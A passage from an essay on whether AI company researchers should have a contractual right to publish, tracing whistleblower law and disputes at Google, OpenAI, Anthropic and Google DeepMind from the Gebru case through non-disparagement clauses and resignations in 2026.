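None of these measures protects someone for publishing ordinary research findings. SB 53 is the only one in force that legislators wrote specifically for AI developers, and its threshold is high. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Gebru's paper described no such incident, so it would not have qualified. She might not have counted as a protected employee either, since her job was to study social effects rather than manage the risk of critical incidents.

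The California laws also limit the audience, because they cover concerns taken to an official or a manager but not those presented at a conference. The EU directive comes closer to a right to publish. It lets workers publicly reveal a breach of law if the authorities fail to act on a report in time, or if the workers reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent.

This gives researchers an incentive to present scientific criticism as an allegation of lawbreaking. To claim protection under section 1102.5, Chatterjee had to argue that the chip paper was a fraud on shareholders and a business partner, not just wrong. A scientist who told managers only that the experiments were poorly designed would have had a much weaker claim, though the scientific point would have been the same. A publication guarantee would let that scientist publish the criticism without accusing anyone of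 a crime.

### A company's claim to secrecy

Academic freedom in universities rests on a public mission that companies lack. Axios' *Tech research becomes hazardous ground* attributed the Gebru dispute partly to mismatched expectations. It argued that companies should not be surprised when the ethicists they hire find problems, but that those researchers "realistically can't expect" the freedom they would have at a university. Cynthia Yeung, who had spent five years at Google, told Axios that employers should make the terms clear before anyone accepts a job. She said universities pay less in exchange for intellectual freedom, while Silicon Valley pays more in exchange for using researchers' names in its publicity and censoring their work "arbitrarily".

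Yeung's proposal would be fair to the researcher, who could turn the job down. It would not help people who read the research, because they did not agree to the terms and cannot see what the company removed. Protecting those readers is the main reason for a guarantee. That reason applies even to a company with no public mission, which still should not present work as science while secretly removing unfavorable findings. A company that prefers full secrecy could publish nothing.

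Some research findings should be kept secret even when readers would benefit from seeing them. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. A researcher with an unlimited right to publish could have given attackers a head start on everyone who still has to replace the affected systems.

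The model clause makes no exception for dangerous findings. Anthropic and OpenAI could call the weaknesses confidential, but if a finding is confidential merely because the company has not released it, the company could withhold any finding and the guarantee would protect nothing. The clause therefore needs a definition of confidential information that excludes a researcher's own results about risk, and a separate ground for withholding findings that would help someone do serious harm.

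Such a ground for withholding details need not undermine the rest of the guarantee. University researchers who find security flaws also commonly wait for a repair before they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI identified a particular danger, told the public that the weaknesses exist, and involved an outside authority. Google pointed to no comparable danger in Gebru's paper. Outsiders still cannot tell whether withholding each detail protects the public or the companies, so the panel would need a member with the expertise and security clearance to check.

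### Research outside the companies

Many critics would rather move the research out of companies than improve the contracts. Hanna and Whittaker wanted tech workers to unionise first, as a check on retaliation. They also wanted critical research free of corporate influence, perhaps funded by a tax on technology companies, and regulation that included whistleblower protection. They argued that the people who profit from AI shape what the public knows about it, while those most likely to suffer from it have little say. They did not think universities were independent enough at the time, since leading computer science departments took large sums from the same companies.

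Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after leaving Google, and Hanna later joined her there. In an essay for the Guardian that month, Gebru argued that large technology companies and military funders set the direction of AI research. She called for government money to support independent institutes.

More recent arguments for working outside the labs have less to do with censorship. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Chandar and Frazier (2026) worry that AI expertise is gathering in a "Silicon Tower" as professors and students leave universities for the labs, and that society may lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the labs build. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late summer 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left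 Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety.

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the brother of Gebru's former manager, urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) argued that safety work inside these companies is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He invited these staff to join groups such as LawZero, a non-profit he had founded "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives" (*Introducing LawZero*). Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. A publication guarantee would not address his objection, because a company could let its researchers publish every warning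 and still continue the race.

He conceded that company staff have "vastly more information and resources" than the public, which is the main argument against relying on outsiders. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* lists several kinds of research that benefit greatly from direct access to the newest models, including tests of dangerous capabilities and of the safeguards against them. Chandar and Frazier themselves note that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can try. Outsiders could not find a flaw in such a model before its release unless the company gave them access.

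Research outside the companies is also short of money and people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety research has moved from universities to companies and to non-profits with more resources. According to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, young, highly cited researchers have been especially likely to move to industry. Outside researchers may also depend on the companies they study. Abdalla and Abdalla found that all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company.

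Hanna and Whittaker anticipated the problem of access and wanted a guarantee that outsiders could see companies' training data and their rules for labelling data and moderating content. A company could refuse a request on the pretext of confidentiality, just as it could with a right to publish. An outsider who had never seen the data would find the refusal harder to challenge than an employee who had worked with it.

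## What later disputes at AI labs show

Supporters and sceptics of publication guarantees disagree about whether a company will keep a written promise once it becomes expensive, whether a restriction that no court would enforce can still silence people, and whether researchers who are hard to replace need a guarantee at all. Disputes at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic since 2021 offer some evidence on each question, but it is indirect because none of them involved a contractual guarantee like the model clause. The evidence also comes mostly from people who quit, lost their jobs or spoke to reporters, so it rarely covers researchers who dropped a paper at a manager's request and stayed in the job.

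### Promises at Google

On 19 February 2021, the day Google dismissed Mitchell, the leaders of its research division told staff at a meeting that they would change publication review before July. Reuters heard a recording of the meeting and reported on it in *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*, published by BusinessLIVE. Maggie Johnson, the division's chief operating officer, said that teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and guide its authors through review. Google would introduce it by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review, the extra check on subjects such as bias in Google's services, "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules.

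Gebru's former team had asked for that clarification but was not satisfied. The day before the meeting, Google had put Marian Croak, a vice president, in charge of ten teams working on responsible AI. Hanna called the appointment "a betrayal" because Google had arranged it behind the team's back and without addressing its demands, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*.

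Clearer rules would not necessarily have given anyone more freedom. Dean told the meeting that he wanted research on subjects such as the environmental costs of technology, but that it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" and ignore Google's efforts to cut emissions. Gebru defended her paper's citation. Whoever was right about the figure, Dean still thought managers could object to a paper's quality, as they had with hers. A questionnaire might have warned Gebru of their objections earlier, but it would not have stopped managers from raising them.

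Eleven days before the meeting, Nicholas Carlini, a coauthor of the paper on personal data in language models, had emailed hundreds of colleagues to show them how Google's lawyers had edited it. The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and told the authors to delete the words "breach" and "sensitive". Google denied that it was trying to control the tone and said the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately. That might explain why the lawyers objected to "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it doesn't explain well why they replaced "dangers" with "risks".

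It is unclear whether Google introduced the questionnaire on time. The company declined to comment on the meeting, and outsiders knew about the promise only through a leak, so they could not hold Google to it.

Four years later, managers had made publication harder at Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain. Seven current and former scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy to the Financial Times, whose report also ran in Ars Technica as *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025). The lab held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the lab today releasing the 2017 transformer papers,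 which underlie modern language models. DeepMind told the Financial Times that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

The embargo seems defensible as ordinary commercial secrecy, although it may slow other people's work, as the head of a European startup complained in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). But three former researchers said DeepMind was especially reluctant to publish papers in which Gemini, Google's model, compared badly with its competitors. Readers who see only the comparisons that Gemini wins will overrate it. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so managers were probably not just protecting Gemini.

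Neither the 2021 pledge nor the 2025 policy put a firm limit on what managers could block. Google has made firmer promises about weapons. A Transformer essay by someone who quit after trying to stop a Pentagon deal describes several of them. The agreement under which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 barred military and intelligence uses of the lab's technology, according to Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive. In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It dropped those limits in February 2025, in an update that Hassabis helped announce, and in April 2026 it signed a classified contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose.

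The principles were company policy, which Google could rewrite. The 2014 promise was part of a contract, but Google had made it to DeepMind's founders, and Hassabis later became a Google executive. DeepMind's researchers apparently had no say in whether to give it up, though they would have had one if the promise had been in their own contracts.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

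In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them for life from criticizing the company, even on the basis of public information. Piper wrote, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

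Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them.

If Altman's account is right, OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it could still have pressured departing employees to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and was ready to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Few people would do the same. The secrecy term also meant that outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or afraid.

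The agreements restricted the freedom to criticise an employer, and OpenAI could have kept them while letting its researchers publish whatever they liked. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried to secure that freedom in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
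2. They would let staff raise these concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let current and former employees take risk-related concerns to the public, provided trade secrets were protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

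OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was important, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. All four signatories who still worked there had withheld their names. OpenAI had by then withdrawn the exit terms, so the four presumably feared ordinary retaliation at work, which changing those terms would not prevent.

The last request goes further than the model clause, which lets a company protect confidential information. But the signatories did not ask for any limit on publication review, so a company could grant all four requests and still block a paper on its ordinary research. The paper's authors could still warn the public of a risk, but perhaps without the data that would make the warning convincing.

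### Lifetime clauses at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, defied a lifetime non-disparagement clause. She objected to the Pentagon contract and to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. She worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, and no manager had blocked any of her papers.

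Liguori first tried to persuade people inside the company. A senior manager turned down her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). She then posted news articles in internal channels, and by her account the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against "aggressive language". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the Pentagon contract, without success. Liguori resigned on 20 October and explained her reasons to the BBC and to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

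Liguori had always been prepared to lose her job, but she told Breese that "being sued by Google is different". In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she encouraged others to speak and distinguished perceived boundaries from real ones. Her colleagues, however, could not know where the real boundaries were until someone risked a lawsuit by testing them.

After she spoke, other employees in Britain checked their contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation. Two current employees spoke to the Post anonymously because they feared retaliation. One thought that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically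 intimidate people", a remark also quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

Google responded in early November. An executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson said that Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety, and confirmed that new contracts no longer banned criticism after employment ended, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google left the old contracts unchanged. Employees wanted the clause removed from those too, because the executive's assurance left them unsure what they could say, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

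They had good reason to want the change in writing. An English court might hold Google to the assurance if a former employee had relied on it, but that person would have to go to court to find out. UK whistleblower law overrides such clauses for some disclosures in the public interest, though not for criticism in general. The assurance also did not help current staff, who apparently could not criticise Google in public even under the new contracts.

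*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the lab's union organisers, reports that by 1 December Google was looking to amend the old contracts as well. If it does, one engineer's decision to speak will have achieved more in six weeks than the petitioners of 2020 got from Google in several months. But Google conceded little. It gave up a clause that it said it did not enforce against former staff, and it kept the military contracts that Liguori had resigned over.

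The two employees' anonymity is weak evidence of the non-disparagement clause's effect, since anyone still at Google might fear for their job even without such a clause. Liguori's fear of a lawsuit is better evidence, because she had already decided to leave. Even an unenforced clause could undermine a publication guarantee, because a researcher who is free to publish an unflattering result might still hesitate to explain it to a journalist. The guarantee would therefore need to override any non-disparagement clause in the same contract.

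### Researchers who are hard to replace

Of the later disputes, the one on OpenAI's economic research team most resembles Gebru's. Tom Cunningham left the team and the company in September 2025 after concluding that it had become hard to publish high-quality research there. In a parting message, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Four people told the magazine anonymously that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures.

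Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in a memo that the company should lead responsibly and take agency for outcomes. OpenAI told WIRED that it had hired a chief economist and expanded its economic research to study AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can fund more research while steering it away from bad news. The dispute concerns researchers' freedom to choose questions as well as to publish. No specific blocked paper has been publicly identified.

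Cunningham left OpenAI and joined the evaluation organisation METR, as Gizmodo noted. Miles Brundage had left a year earlier, partly for a similar reason. He had helped write OpenAI's publication policies and thought some limits reasonable in industry, but the constraints had become too much for him. OpenAI then disbanded the team he led, which had included the economic researchers, and moved its staff to other teams, according to Fortune (2024). Both men regained their freedom to publish by leaving, but their departures did not release any research they had to leave behind.

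By autumn 2026 some researchers were criticising their employers without leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that several colleagues publicly endorsed these concerns while still working there. In a risk report that METR reviewed that October, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed. Under the exit terms OpenAI withdrew in 2024, a former employee could have lost their equity for a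 remark like Robinson's.

All of these people were exercising the freedom to criticise, and a shortage of talent probably helped protect them. Curi writes that companies have offered the most sought-after researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and largely let them say what they like on social media. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped push the company towards supporting regulation. It is hard to tell how much the researchers achieved, because OpenAI attributed its policy positions mainly to what it saw in its own technology, and executives were also under political pressure.

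On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. That may be true, and AI companies have secrets that would be dangerous to leak. But Google gave a similar reason for dismissing Mitchell, and in both cases the employer holds most of the evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished the employees for dissent, or whether any of the three freedoms was at stake.

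Bargaining power also protects some people much better than others. A company will tolerate a lot from someone it needs to train its next model, but it may need an economist or an ethicist less. Gebru was well known and had wide support inside Google, yet she did not get her job back. Bargaining power also depends on being able to work for a competitor. Some DeepMind staff in Britain have noncompete agreements that can prevent this for up to a year. Google said that it used these agreements selectively and that its contracts were in line with market standards, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. In California, where Google is based, such agreements are unenforceable.

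A union could extend to other staff the protection that researchers have when their skills are scarce. Staff at DeepMind's London office, with about 1,200 employees, were due to vote on forming one soon after Steinhorn's article appeared. Organisers wanted staff to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds, which concerns what researchers work on rather than what they publish. They also wanted to act before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable.

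DeepMind argued that a union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours. The company has a point, because when British law forces an employer to recognise a union, it requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. The union could therefore win a right to publish only if Google agreed to discuss one. Google would have little reason to agree unless it feared losing researchers it could not replace.
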